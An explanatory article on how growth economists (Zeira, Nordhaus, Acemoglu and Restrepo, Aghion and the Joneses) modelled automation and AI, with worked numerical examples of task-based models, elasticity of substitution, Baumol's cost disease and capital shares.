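# How growth theory modelled artificial intelligence before ChatGPT

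## The growth theory these models start from

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why output per person rises over time, how fast it can keep rising, and how the gains are divided between workers and the owners of capital. Its standard models describe a whole economy with a handful of equations. Between 2015 and 2020, a small group of economists used these models to study what happens when machines take over more of the work of producing goods, and then of research. The group included William Nordhaus, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, and Philippe Aghion writing with Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Several of them built on a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998.

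Nordhaus (2017) reports in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the cost of a standard computation fell 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. But total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States grew only about 1.0% a year over 2000–14. TFP growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain, and economists usually treat it as a rough measure of technical progress. TFP growth had peaked in the 1950s and slowed after 1970, just as computers spread, which was a puzzle for economists modelling AI.

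The 53% figure needs correcting. A cost that fell 53% a year for 74 years would end up about 10^24 times lower, but the whole axis of Nordhaus's chart covers a factor of only 10^16. The chart fits computing power per dollar growing 53% a year, which means its cost fell by about 35% a year. That is still very fast compared with 1.0%. Why did so much progress in one technology add so little to the total, and could that change abruptly?

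### Output, income shares and the residual

A production function is a rule that gives total output for any quantities of the inputs. The most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is a number between 0 and 1. Take A = 1, α = 1/3, 27 machines and 8 workers. The cube root of 27 is 3, and 8 to the power two-thirds is 4, so output is 12. Doubling both inputs doubles output to 24. Doubling only the machines raises it to about 15, because each extra machine adds less than the one before while the workforce stays the same.

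The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the rest is the labour share. In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output. In the example, one more worker adds about 1 unit of output, so the 8 workers together earn 8. One more machine adds about 0.15, so the 27 machines earn 4. Capital's share is therefore 4/12, or one third, which is α. With this production function, it stays at one third however many machines the economy has. Without perfect competition, α no longer equals capital's share of income. Nordhaus points out that nobody can observe α directly, so he uses the income share in its place.

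Economists calculate TFP growth by subtraction:

growth of Y = TFP growth + α × growth of K + (1−α) × growth of L

Suppose output grows 3% a year, capital 3% and labour 1.5%, with α at one third. Capital accounts for one percentage point of output growth and labour for another. The remaining percentage point is TFP growth, which includes the effects of new technology and better management as well as any measurement error.

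This arithmetic explains part of the puzzle, because an industry contributes to total productivity growth only in proportion to its share of output. If computer-making accounts for 1% of output and its productivity grows 50% a year, it adds half a point a year to the economy's TFP growth. Computers can add much more than that only if their share of output rises as they get cheaper, and it could just as easily fall. Nordhaus points out that people cannot eat electronic output, and that production also needs labour, energy and materials.

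### Balanced growth and Kaldor's facts

Capital comes from saving. Each year an economy invests a fraction s of its output in new capital and loses a fraction δ of its old capital to wear:

change in K = s × Y − δ × K

With output of 100, capital of 300, a saving rate of 24% and wear of 5% a year, the economy adds 24 units of capital and loses 15, so its capital grows by 9, or 3%. If it had started with only 200 units, it would have added 24 and lost 10, and its capital would have grown by 7%. Output would have grown by only about 4.3% on the other numbers used above, so the ratio of capital to output would climb until it reached 3.

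At that ratio the economy is on a balanced growth path: output grows at a constant rate, capital grows at the same rate, and the income shares of capital and labour do not move. Setting the growth of K equal to the growth of Y in the accounting equation gives the rate at which output per worker grows on such a path:

growth of output per worker = TFP growth / (1−α)

With TFP growth of 1% and an α of one third, output per worker grows 1.5% a year. If the labour force also grows 1.5%, total output grows 3%, as in the example. TFP growth is divided by (1−α) because better technology raises output, and some of the extra output is saved and invested in more capital. This feedback only multiplies TFP growth, though. If TFP stops growing, output per worker eventually stops growing too, because each new machine adds less than the last.

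The case for balanced growth as a description of real economies goes back to Nicholas Kaldor, who listed six "stylized" facts in 1961. According to *The New Kaldor Facts* (Jones and Romer, 2010), they summarised the patterns that economists had found in national accounts and shaped the models they were building to explain them. Labour productivity and capital per worker had both grown at sustained rates, while the return on capital and the division of income between capital and labour had been roughly stable. A balanced growth path reproduces these patterns. In the example, capital earns a third of output and is worth three times output, so its return before depreciation stays at about 11% a year.

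These facts became the test for any model of automation, and it is hard to pass. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply it to Zeira's model, in which automation amounts to raising α. If α rises from one third to one half in the formula above, 1% TFP growth yields 2% growth per worker instead of 1.5%, and capital's share of income rises from a third to a half. Automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution, so both numbers should have climbed for two centuries. In the United States at least, they did not for most of the twentieth century. A model used to predict the effects of AI must first account for the steam engine, electricity and the semiconductor without making growth accelerate.

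The evidence for steady growth is stronger than the evidence for constant factor shares. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts growth in US income per person at a steady rate of around 2% a year for 150 years. But in the abstract of a 2003 paper (*Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*), he calls the belief in constant capital shares "misguided", since they show large trends and swings in many countries and industries. Nordhaus's series for the US capital share stays between 30% and 42% from 1948 to 2015, with a rise since 1990. The test should therefore allow a model in which capital's share drifts by several points, but it still rules out one in which nearly all income goes to capital after a century of automation.

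It is a mistake to assume that the capital share must stay constant. Nordhaus (2015), in the first version of his paper, recounts that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and economics, predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a man can do, and that productivity would not greatly accelerate. Simon assumed a nearly constant capital share and concluded that workers would receive almost all the gains. Nordhaus thinks the assumption was wrong, because if computers can do everything people can, there is no reason for the share to stay constant.

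### The elasticity of substitution

Whether capital's share of income, α, stays constant depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms raise the amount of capital they use per worker by about σ per cent. When σ is 0.5, they use only about 0.5% more capital per worker, so their spending on capital falls relative to their wage bill. When σ is 1.25, it rises. When σ is exactly 1, the lower price and the extra capital cancel out and α stays constant, which is the Cobb-Douglas case. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Many papers use a parameter ρ instead, where σ = 1/(1−ρ), so a negative ρ means σ is below 1.

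A production function that allows any value of σ is

Y = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and under competition the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is (K/L)^ρ. Start with one unit of each input, so that output is 1 and each side earns half. Then hold labour at one unit, which makes it the scarce input, and let capital multiply.

| σ | Labour's share after capital grows 10-fold | Labour's share after capital grows 100-fold | Output after capital grows 100-fold |
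|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 99% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| 1.25 | 39% | 28% | 16.7 |

With σ at 0.5, labour becomes the scarce input as capital accumulates and receives nearly all income, while output can never exceed 2. With σ at 1.25, labour's share shrinks towards zero and output eventually grows in proportion to capital. Production also no longer requires workers, since 100 units of capital alone would still produce about 3 units of output. Nordhaus uses 1.25 in his simulation of an economic singularity, his term for a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply.

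These numbers conflict with Kaldor's observation that the capital share is roughly constant. If computers and other equipment get cheaper at a steady rate, the capital share moves towards zero or one unless σ equals 1. More generally, according to the abstract of Jones's 2003 paper, standard theory permits steady growth with exponentially falling equipment prices only if the production function is Cobb-Douglas. The automation models relax this requirement by letting the set of tasks that capital performs change as capital gets cheaper. The two changes can then have offsetting effects on the capital share.

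### Why ideas differ from other inputs

Everything so far takes growth in A as given. To explain it, economists start from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at the same time. Paul Romer put this property at the centre of growth theory in 1990, work for which he shared the 2018 Nobel prize with Nordhaus. Jones illustrates it with a spreadsheet program. Giving a million workers computers means building a million computers, but the program's code has to be written only once for all of them to use it.

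Because ideas are nonrival, a second factory can use the same blueprint as the first, though it needs its own land, machines and workers. Doubling these physical inputs alone therefore doubles output, and doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it. So income per person depends on the amount of capital per person but on the total stock of ideas.

The equation that describes how research produces new ideas is the idea production function. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model, and in the notation that he still uses the equation reads

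new ideas per year = R^λ × A^φ

R is the number of researchers and A is the stock of existing ideas. If the exponent λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the discoveries, because some of their effort is duplicated. The exponent φ, the returns to existing ideas, measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones.

Suppose λ is 1, the number of researchers is fixed and the stock of ideas doubles. If φ is 1, the same researchers find twice as many ideas a year, so knowledge keeps growing at the same rate. If φ is 0, they find as many as before, so the growth rate halves. If φ is −2, they find a quarter as many, so the growth rate falls to an eighth of what it was, and keeping it steady would take eight times as many researchers. Any φ below 1 makes each further percentage gain in knowledge harder to achieve, and a negative φ also makes each new idea harder to find.

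Romer's original model had φ equal to 1. It follows that a larger research force produces permanently faster growth, which economists call a scale effect. Jones's objection in 1995 was empirical: the record of the industrial economies did not show it. Research effort had grown enormously, and growth rates had not. With φ below 1, constant growth requires that R^λ rise exactly as fast as the difficulty of finding ideas, and that gives

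long-run growth of A = λ × growth of R / (1−φ)

If λ is 1, φ is −2 and the number of researchers grows 3% a year, knowledge grows 1% a year. If φ is 0 instead, knowledge grows 3% a year. Jones (2021) estimates φ at about −2 from aggregate US data.

This formula depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Suppose a government doubles the share of the population in research and keeps it there. With φ at 1, the growth rate doubles permanently. With φ at −2, knowledge grows faster for a while, then returns to its old growth rate at a level about 26% higher than it would otherwise have reached. Population size still matters in such a model. Jones (1998) notes in *Growth* that in idea-based models in general, it can affect the long-run level of income instead of its growth rate. Because the share of people who work in research cannot exceed 100%, growth in researchers must eventually come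 from population growth.

Jones doubts that better researchers could substitute for more researchers. Twenty years of schooling make a researcher more productive than someone with none, but giving the next generation the same twenty years brings no further gain in productivity.

Jones acknowledges that this theory is hard to reconcile with 150 years of 2% growth. By his accounting, population growth explains only around 20% of US growth since 1950. More than 80% came from rising education, a better allocation of talent and resources, and a rising share of people in research, none of which can continue for ever. The steady growth in Kaldor's facts may therefore come from a series of one-off gains, in which case growth would slow as they run out. Jones sees machines that do research as one possible way to avoid this slowdown, since their number need not follow the birth rate.

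### The order in which the models appeared

- In 1998 Zeira published his growth model, in which machines replace workers in one task after another.
- In September 2015 Nordhaus issued the first version of his singularity paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US organisation whose working papers circulate before peer review. The revised draft dates from January 2017.
- In 2016 the NBER issued Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), *The Race Between Machine and Man*, in which firms automate old tasks while also inventing new ones for people. The *American Economic Review* published it in 2018.
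- In February 2017 Aghion and colleagues completed the first version of their chapter, which extends automation to research. The University of Chicago Press published it in 2019.
- In 2021 the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published Nordhaus's final version.

In 2023 Jones corrected a proof in the 2019 chapter after the economist Philip Trammell found an error, and in January 2026 he replaced the proof with a more elegant one that he credits to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

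## Automation as moving tasks from workers to machines

In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, α measures the share of the economy's work that machines do, so it rises whenever firms automate a task. The standard formula treats α as a fixed number, so capital's share of income stays constant.

### Zeira's model

Output comes from a list of tasks, which the economy combines by a Cobb-Douglas rule:

Y = A × X1^a1 × X2^a2 × … × Xn^an

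X1 is the amount of task 1 done, X2 the amount of task 2, and so on. The exponents add up to 1 and measure how much each task matters. Zeira thought of the X's as intermediate goods, while Aghion and colleagues call them tasks, and both readings work. One worker can do one unit of any task. Once someone invents a machine for a task, one unit of capital can do one unit of it instead.

Suppose there are three tasks with exponents of one third each, A is 1, and the economy again has 27 machines and 8 workers. Machines exist only for the first task, so all 27 work on it. The other two tasks matter equally, so four workers go to each. Output is the product of the cube roots of 27, 4 and 4, or about 7.6. The ordinary Cobb-Douglas function with α equal to one third, K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), gives 12 for the same inputs, so output here equals that function times a constant of 0.63.

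Now an inventor creates a machine that can do the second task. Firms want it because a worker cost 0.63 units of output before the invention and a machine only 0.09. They split their machines evenly between the first two tasks and move all eight workers to the third, and output rises to 11.3. The production function is still Cobb-Douglas, but α is now two thirds.

In general, α is the sum of the exponents of the tasks that machines do. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, buyers spend a fixed share of their money on each task, whatever its price. When machines take over a task from workers, that task's share of national income moves from wages to the owners of capital, and it doesn't shrink if machines later become cheaper.

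Automation also raises long-run growth per worker, which equals g/(1−α), where g is TFP growth and α is the share of work done by machines. If g is 1%, growth per worker is 3% a year when machines do two thirds of the work and 10% when they do nine tenths.

The model conflicts with Kaldor's facts because automation raises both the growth rate and capital's share of income. Slower TFP growth could offset the effect on growth. If α rose from one third to one half while g fell from 1.33% to 1%, growth per worker could stay at 2% throughout, but the slowdown would have to match the pace of automation for a century or more. Capital's share would still climb from a third to a half, because it equals α whatever happens to g.

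### New tasks for people

Acemoglu and Restrepo keep Zeira's tasks and add a second kind of invention, which creates new tasks that people do better than machines. In their historical example, the Second Industrial Revolution, railways replaced the stagecoach and cranes replaced dock workers, but the same changes created work for engineers, machinists, repairmen, conductors and managers. If new work appears as fast as machines take over old work, the automated share of tasks can stay constant through two centuries of automation.

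The model numbers tasks by their complexity. At any date the economy uses the tasks from N−1 to N, a range that always has a width of 1. When someone invents a more complex task, N rises and the simplest task drops out of use. Early power looms, for example, do not work with modern textile technology. Machines can do every task up to a point I, somewhere inside the range, and people can do all of them. The automated share is the part of the range that lies below I:

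β = I − N + 1

The model assumes that a machine is equally productive in every task it can do, while a worker's productivity in task i, γ(i), rises with the task's complexity. This gives labour a comparative advantage in newer tasks, and the rest of the model depends on it. If the wage is w, a unit of task i costs w/γ(i) when a worker does it and r, the machine's rental cost, when a machine does. Firms use machines for a task if the technology exists and r is lower than w/γ(i).

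Suppose N is 10 and I is 9.4. The economy uses tasks 9 to 10, and machines do 40% of them. Inventors then raise I to 9.5, and the automated share rises to 50%. If other inventors also raise N to 10.1, the range becomes 9.1 to 10.1, and the automated share returns to 40%. Workers still have 60% of the tasks, but theirs now run from 9.5 to 10.1 instead of 9.4 to 10, and they are more productive in this higher range.

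When the frontiers I and N advance at the same speed, the effect is the same as if every worker became steadily more productive while machines kept a fixed share of the work. In standard growth theory, this is the only form of technical change consistent with a balanced growth path. If each worker's productivity rises by about 1% for every 0.01 of extra task complexity and both frontiers move 0.02 a year, output per worker grows 2% a year. At that speed, workers do each new task for 30 years, machines do it for another 20, and then it disappears.

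Zeira's model is a special case of this one. When σ between tasks is 1 and γ is the same for every task, output is a constant times K^β × L^(1−β). Automation raises the exponent on capital, as in Zeira's model, and creating new tasks lowers it.

### Why the two frontiers keep pace

So far, the model has only assumed that I and N move at the same speed. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain this balance through the rewards for research. The economy has a fixed number of scientists, who can automate the next task in line or invent a new one. A patent on automating a task is worth what firms save by using a machine instead of a worker. A patent on a new task is worth what firms save by using workers in that task instead of machines in the old task it replaces. Scientists move to whichever work pays better, and the economy is in balance when the two pay the same.

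To illustrate what happens after a burst of automation, suppose σ between tasks is 1, γ rises as above, and a machine costs 2% more to rent than it would produce if machines did every task. Suppose also that a patent's profits fall by 0.5% for each 1% rise in the cost of the input it works with. These numbers are chosen for simplicity and do not come from the paper.

| | 40% of tasks automated | 50% of tasks automated |
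|---|---|---|
| Cost of a worker, relative to a machine, in the next task in line for automation | 31% higher | 23% higher |
| Cost of a worker, relative to a machine, in the newest task | 28% lower | 25% lower |
| Value of a patent on automation | 100 | 80 |
| Value of a patent on a new task | 100 | 86 |

The next task to be automated is now more complex, and workers are about 10% more productive in it. Wages have also risen, but only by about 4%, once savers have built the extra machines that automation requires. A worker in that task therefore costs less per unit of work, so automating the task saves less. Scientists gradually move from automation to creating new tasks, N rises faster than I, and the automated share falls back towards 40%.

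Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) write in *The Race between Man and Machine* that automation "encourages the creation of new tasks". In the long run it does so only relative to further automation, because the higher wage makes new tasks less rewarding too, as the last row of the table shows. The balance is stable because automation loses more of its value than new tasks do. The proof requires scientists to be sufficiently good at automating relative to inventing tasks. If they are much worse at automating, no automation takes place and workers do everything. In intermediate cases, the economy can have several balanced paths.

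The automated share returns to 40% after a burst caused by a lucky run of inventions, but if scientists have become permanently better at automation, the economy settles at a higher automated share and a lower labour share. In the illustration, raising their productivity at automating, relative to inventing tasks, by about 8% moves the resting point from 40% to 50%, and doubling it moves the resting point to about 70%. The mechanism therefore prevents runaway automation but can still let labour's share fall considerably. A technology like AI looks much more like a permanent improvement in automating than a run of luck.

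### When everything gets automated

In the illustration, machines never do more than 80% of the tasks, however good the scientists become at automation. At that point a worker in the next task costs exactly as much as a machine, so firms would not use machines invented to automate more tasks.

In the long run, the cost of renting a machine depends on how patient savers are, how fast machines wear out and how fast the economy grows. Workers keep some tasks if this cost is above B, the output that one machine would add each year if machines did every task. If it is below B, there is a long-run path on which machines do every task. Labour can then cost more than a machine even in the newest task, so nobody gains by inventing tasks for people. The economy keeps growing by accumulating machines alone, and labour's share of income is zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the "horse equilibrium",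 after the economist Wassily Leontief, who compared workers with the horses that engines had made redundant.

A large rise in B, or savers becoming more patient, can push an economy across this line. In the illustration, the rental cost is only 2% above B, so a 3% rise in B is enough to move the economy from 40% automation towards 100%. If the gap were wider, it would take a larger change to cross the line. No one knows how wide the gap is in a real economy, because no economy has ever run without workers, so B has never been observed.

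The stability also depends on an unusual rule about patents. In the main model, an inventor who replaces an older technology must compensate its owner, so a new technology earns only the extra saving it brings. Most growth models instead assume that the newcomer takes the old owner's profits without compensation. When Acemoglu and Restrepo adopt that assumption, their result weakens considerably. In the illustration, raising the automated share from 40% to 50% lengthens the time before a new task replaces a newly automated one from 20 to 25 years, and shortens the time a new task stays with workers from 30 to 25 years. Automation becomes the better investment, so more of it follows. Unless automating gets harder as it approaches the newest tasks, the economy has no stable balance and drifts towards using only machines or only workers.

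The proof also requires a limited number of scientists, so that the economy does not grow too quickly. If firms expect wages to rise steeply, inventing a labour-intensive task looks unprofitable even while wages are low, because the task will soon be expensive to perform.

### New job titles and employment

Nobody observes tasks directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo use job titles as a stand-in. The economist Jeffrey Lin had compared editions of the US government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, and the census indexes of 1990 and 2000, to find which titles in each occupation were new. In 2000, about 70% of software developers held new titles. In 1980, six of the nine job titles for management analysts were new, according to the American Economic Association's *Man vs machine* (2018).

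The working paper matches these data with employment in 330 occupations from the 1980, 1990 and 2000 censuses and a 2007 survey. An occupation whose share of new titles was 10 percentage points higher at the start of a decade grew about 5% faster over that decade, with a standard error of 1.3. Total employment grew 17.5% between 1980 and 2007. It would have grown about 8.7% if occupations with new titles had grown no faster than those without, so new titles account for roughly half the increase.

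That figure gives an occupation with a few thousand workers the same weight as one with millions. The appendix shows what happens otherwise:

| Comparison by decade | Extra growth for 10 points more new titles | Points of the 17.5% growth that it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 5.1% | 8.8 |
| Controls for workers' age, sex, race, origin and schooling, and for the occupation's size | 3.8% | 6.6 |
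| Same, weighted by employment in 1980 | 1.4% (not significant) | 2.5 |
| Same, without three large occupations | 3.5% | 6.1 |

The three occupations are office supervisors, office clerks and production supervisors, which together employed about 4 million people in 1980. They had many new titles that year and then shrank. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat them as outliers, and excluding them restores the link in the comparison by decade. But over the whole period from 1980 to 2007, the weighted link is close to zero, and it remains statistically insignificant without the three. The weighted estimates are more relevant to how many jobs new tasks create, and they are weak. The offices that acquired new kinds of clerical work were also among the places where computers spread next, which fits the model's account of how a task ages.

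A 2018 brief that the two economists wrote for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy extends the period to 2015 and finds a larger share, with about 60% of some 50 million added jobs associated with the faster growth of occupations with new titles. That too is a correlation. An occupation may acquire new titles because it is already growing, and counting the titles at the start of the period only partly removes the problem.

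The longest record comes from *New Frontiers* (2024), which links eight decades of new job titles to US census data and patents. Most people working in 2018 were in job specialties that did not exist in 1940. This is better evidence that new work matters, because it does not depend on comparing growth rates between occupations. Between 1940 and 1980 most new work was in middle-paid production and clerical jobs, but since 1980 it has appeared mainly in high-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

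Some workers may have a much greater advantage in new tasks than others. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, occupations with 10 percentage points more new job titles initially employed workers with 0.35 more years of schooling on average. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect new tasks to become standardised over time and open up to less educated workers. Average schooling in these occupations does fall, but only by 0.04 years after 30 years, around an eighth of the initial gap.

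### Whether people keep the newest tasks

The model's premise is about the future, but all of this evidence comes from the past. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer Leontief by saying that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. The model assumes this through γ without explaining it. It also assumes that machines cannot do a new task at first. In the illustration, scientists need 30 years to catch up with it.

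The two assumptions are separate, and AI more directly threatens the assumption that new work is automated only after a delay. A power loom could not learn bookkeeping, so a new kind of work could not be automated until someone designed a machine for it. A general system that learns new tasks as quickly as people do could take over a task in the year it appears, even if people are also very good at it. The job-title records cannot show whether this is happening. The MIT brief's data end in 2015 and the *New Frontiers* data in 2018, before generative AI was in wide use, and both record when kinds of work appear but not how long people keep doing them.

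Nordhaus made the sharpest objection in his 2017 draft. He accepts that the race between automation and new tasks describes the past well, and expects that by the time AI has mastered the tasks of 2016, a whole new list will have appeared, such as designing autonomous cars. But he argues that superintelligent machines would also take over the work of automating tasks, and could then automate faster than new tasks arise. Earlier inventions made people more productive, whereas these machines would replace human intelligence. For example, labour productivity doubles when an aircraft goes from two pilots to one, and becomes infinite when it goes from one to none. He calls the argument "highly speculative".

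In terms of the model, Nordhaus removes the fixed supply of human scientists. One reply is that machines able to automate research could also invent new tasks. The balance would then depend on the relative productivity of research that automates tasks and research that creates them, so if AI doubled both, the automated share would not change. This reply has two weaknesses. It assumes that people would get the new tasks the machines invent, and very fast growth makes such tasks unprofitable.

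In this model, full automation requires machines cheap enough to push the rental cost below B, however quickly new tasks can be automated. Even if machines could do every task on the day it was invented, workers in the illustration would still do a fifth of the tasks, the newest ones, because they are so productive at these that hiring them is cheaper than renting a machine.

But Nordhaus has cheap machines in mind. His singularity starts from computing power that improves rapidly every year, while Acemoglu and Restrepo hold the productivity of a machine in each task constant. If AI keeps raising B, the economy eventually crosses the line and workers lose their last fifth. Nordhaus's objection therefore holds if machines keep getting cheaper relative to what they produce, but not if they only get faster at learning.

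The model also leaves out two limits. It assumes that workers' productivity keeps rising with the complexity of tasks. If there is a most complex task that a person can do, advancing automation will eventually reach it, and new tasks beyond that point will not help workers. A society may also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges, priests and lawmakers, even when machines could do them. Those tasks would stay with workers whatever the price of capital.

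## Why hard-to-automate tasks hold growth back

Acemoglu and Restrepo explain a stable capital share by assuming that inventors create new tasks for people, while Aghion and colleagues explain it with a fixed list of tasks. In the latter model, machines take over one task after another, and the goods they make become so cheap that buyers spend a shrinking share of their income on them. Spending shifts towards the work that people still do, and that work then determines how fast the economy grows.

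### Baumol's cost disease

The idea comes from the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of GDP, while slower ones, including many services, take up a larger share. His best-known example was a string quartet. Four musicians need as long to play a piece as they always have, but their pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so a concert gets more expensive every year relative to a car. Economists call this the cost disease.

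Coey (2025), in a blog post on AI and growth, illustrates the problem with an economy that makes only houses and code. It has 100 workers, each of whom can make one unit of either good a year, and buyers want exactly one unit of code with every house. Fifty people build and fifty write code, so the economy produces 50 houses a year. If programmers become ten times as productive, about nine of them are enough, about 91 people can build, and output rises by 82%. If they become ten times as productive again, about one programmer is enough and output rises by another 9%. After that, no improvement in programming can add more than about 1%.

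Programmers' share of spending falls from 50% to 9% and then to 1%, so code has less and less weight in total growth, however fast it improves. Coey's buyers never substitute one good for the other, which makes σ zero, but growth fades in the same way for any σ below 1.

### The race between automation and falling prices

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, output is a kind of average over all tasks:

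Y = A × (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

X is the amount of each task that gets done. When ρ is −1, σ is 0.5 and the average is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the low values. If half the tasks are at 200 units and half are at 400, output is about 267. Even if the second half rose without limit, output would stay below 400. The tasks stuck at 200 are weak links, meaning essential tasks whose slow improvement limits total output however much the others improve.

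Workers and machines do tasks one for one, as in Zeira's model. If firms spread their machines evenly over the automated share β and their workers evenly over the rest, output is

Y = A × [β × (K/β)^ρ + (1−β) × (L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and under competition

capital's share / labour's share = (β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

The first term rises when firms automate more tasks. The second falls when machines multiply, because ρ is negative. With ρ at −1, A at 1 and 100 workers, the two forces look like this:

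| | Machines | Automated share | Output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 50% | 267 | 33% |
| Twice as many machines | 400 | 50% | 320 | 20% |
| More automation | 200 | 60% | 294 | 53% |
| Both | 400 | 60% | 400 | 36% |

Doubling the machines doubles the quantity of automated goods, but their price falls by 64%, so buyers spend 64 units of output on them instead of 89. More automation, by contrast, raises capital's share because buyers now pay machine owners for 60% of the tasks instead of 50%. To hold capital's share at a third, the share of tasks automated would have to rise to 59% when the number of machines doubles, and to 67% when it doubles again. Aghion and colleagues do not claim to know which effect is stronger, because that depends on how research turns into automation, and they think economists know too little about that. They therefore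 try out different paths for β, the share of tasks automated.

Automation also raises output without any extra machines, from 267 to 294 in the table. The same 200 machines are spread over more tasks, so each automated task gets less machine work, while the same 100 workers can put more labour into each of the fewer tasks left to them. Output changes exactly as it would if every worker became 56% more productive and every machine 31% less productive. Aghion and colleagues therefore describe automation as labour-augmenting and capital-depleting, which they admit is surprising, since one might expect it to make capital more productive. If σ is above 1, automation instead augments capital and depletes labour. Automation raises output only while each automated task gets more machine work than each remaining task gets labour.

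US national accounts fit this description. In the draft paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that between 1950 and 2023 the productivity of labour in the private business sector rose 2.3% a year, while that of capital fell 1.0% a year. The spread of capital over more tasks would explain the fall without American machines having got worse.

### Balanced growth with almost everything automated

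Suppose that every year inventors automate a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do, so the number of remaining tasks shrinks but never reaches zero. If θ is 1%, machines do 63% of tasks after 100 years, 95% after 300 and more than 99% after 500. The number of tasks that depend on labour falls by about 1% a year, so with a fixed workforce each remaining task gets about 1% more labour. When σ is 0.5, these two changes together raise every worker's productivity by 2% a year. In general, the rate is θ/(1−σ).

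Output eventually grows at that rate too, with no population growth and no other technical progress. Capital's share of income settles at

capital's share = (s/(g+δ))^ρ

where s is the saving rate, g output growth and δ wear. The expression in brackets is the ratio of capital to output on a balanced path. With s at 21%, g at 2% and δ at 5%, the ratio is 3, and raising it to the power −1 gives one third. After 500 years, people do less than 1% of the tasks and earn about two thirds of national income. Everything else has become so cheap that most spending goes on the little they still do.

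Capital's one-third share depends on the numbers chosen. If σ is 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the saving rate, growth rate and wear stay the same, capital's share is only 8%, though a lower A would raise it. The result also requires automation to be slow enough. Restrepo pointed out to Aghion and colleagues that capital's share goes to 100% if θ is too high relative to saving. In the example, the limit is automating 8% of the remaining tasks a year. Above that, effective labour grows faster than savers can build machines, so machines become the scarce input and output grows 16% a year, the saving rate minus wear.

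Jones and Tonetti have since tried to measure the path of β. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in the private business sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. Firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, at a fairly steady pace, close to what the balanced-growth case assumes. With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, that rate implies that automation raised the productivity of labour by 2.4% a year, close to the 2.3% in the national accounts. But the match depends on a language model's judgement about what machines could do in 1950, and if the true rate were half as high, automation would explain only about half of the 2.3%.

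### When machines also improve

The balanced-growth result assumes that automation is the only kind of technical progress, a restriction Aghion and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, a tractor can take over ploughing, but tractors never improve. If machines also improve, growth generally stops being balanced, and either the growth rate or capital's share tends to rise over time. One exception, which Aghion and colleagues call a "knife-edge" result, is when machines improve at exactly the rate needed to offset automation spreading capital more thinly across tasks. In 2024 Benjamin Jones and X. Liu built a model in which the two forces balance while automation is still far from complete, because automation raises capital's share and better machines lower it.

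The two other simulations in the 2019 chapter add progress in A:

- *Constant capital share.* A grows 2% a year, and for 150 years β rises at just the speed that keeps capital's share fixed. Growth does not stay constant, as Kaldor's facts require, but speeds up. In this case output growth equals the growth of A plus β times the growth of capital, so extra capital adds more to growth as machines take over more tasks. If capital and output grew at the same rate, an economy with 40% of its tasks automated would grow 3.3% a year and one with 60% would grow 5%. When automation stops after year 150, capital's share falls and growth drops back towards 2%.
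- *Alternating regimes.* Periods of automation and periods without any take turns, each lasting thirty years, and A grows 0.4% a year throughout. Capital's share and growth rise while firms are automating and fall when they pause. By year 100, capital's share is still fairly high but growth is already low, which resembles the United States in the years before the chapter appeared.

The resemblance is weak evidence, because Aghion and colleagues say that changing the parameters produces a wide range of outcomes, including some in which capital's share ends up above its year-100 level instead of below it. The simulations show that a model with weak links can reproduce Kaldor's facts, but only if automation follows particular paths, and the model doesn't explain why it would.

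Jones and Tonetti explain the gains from automation differently. In the 2019 model, firms want a machine for a task long before inventors make the task automatable, so output jumps when the machine arrives. In their model, firms switch when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker does not. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in the private business sector improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

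They also ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving as they did. Capital's share would have fallen almost to zero, and at least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Improving the machines that did the tasks of 1950 would have met the same limit as Coey's programmers. The exact percentage is uncertain. It is 57% when σ is 0.1 and 134% when σ is 0.5, and a figure above 100% means that productivity would have fallen.

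### Capital shares by industry

If automation works as the model describes, capital's share should rise within the industries that automate, while those industries shrink relative to the rest. Aghion and colleagues looked for the rise in capital's share in US data. Since about 2000, it has risen in agriculture, construction, chemicals, computer manufacturing, motor vehicles, publishing, telecommunications, and wholesale and retail trade. In education, health and government, it has been stable or has risen slightly since 1990, after a large fall between 1950 and 1980 that Aghion and colleagues cannot explain.

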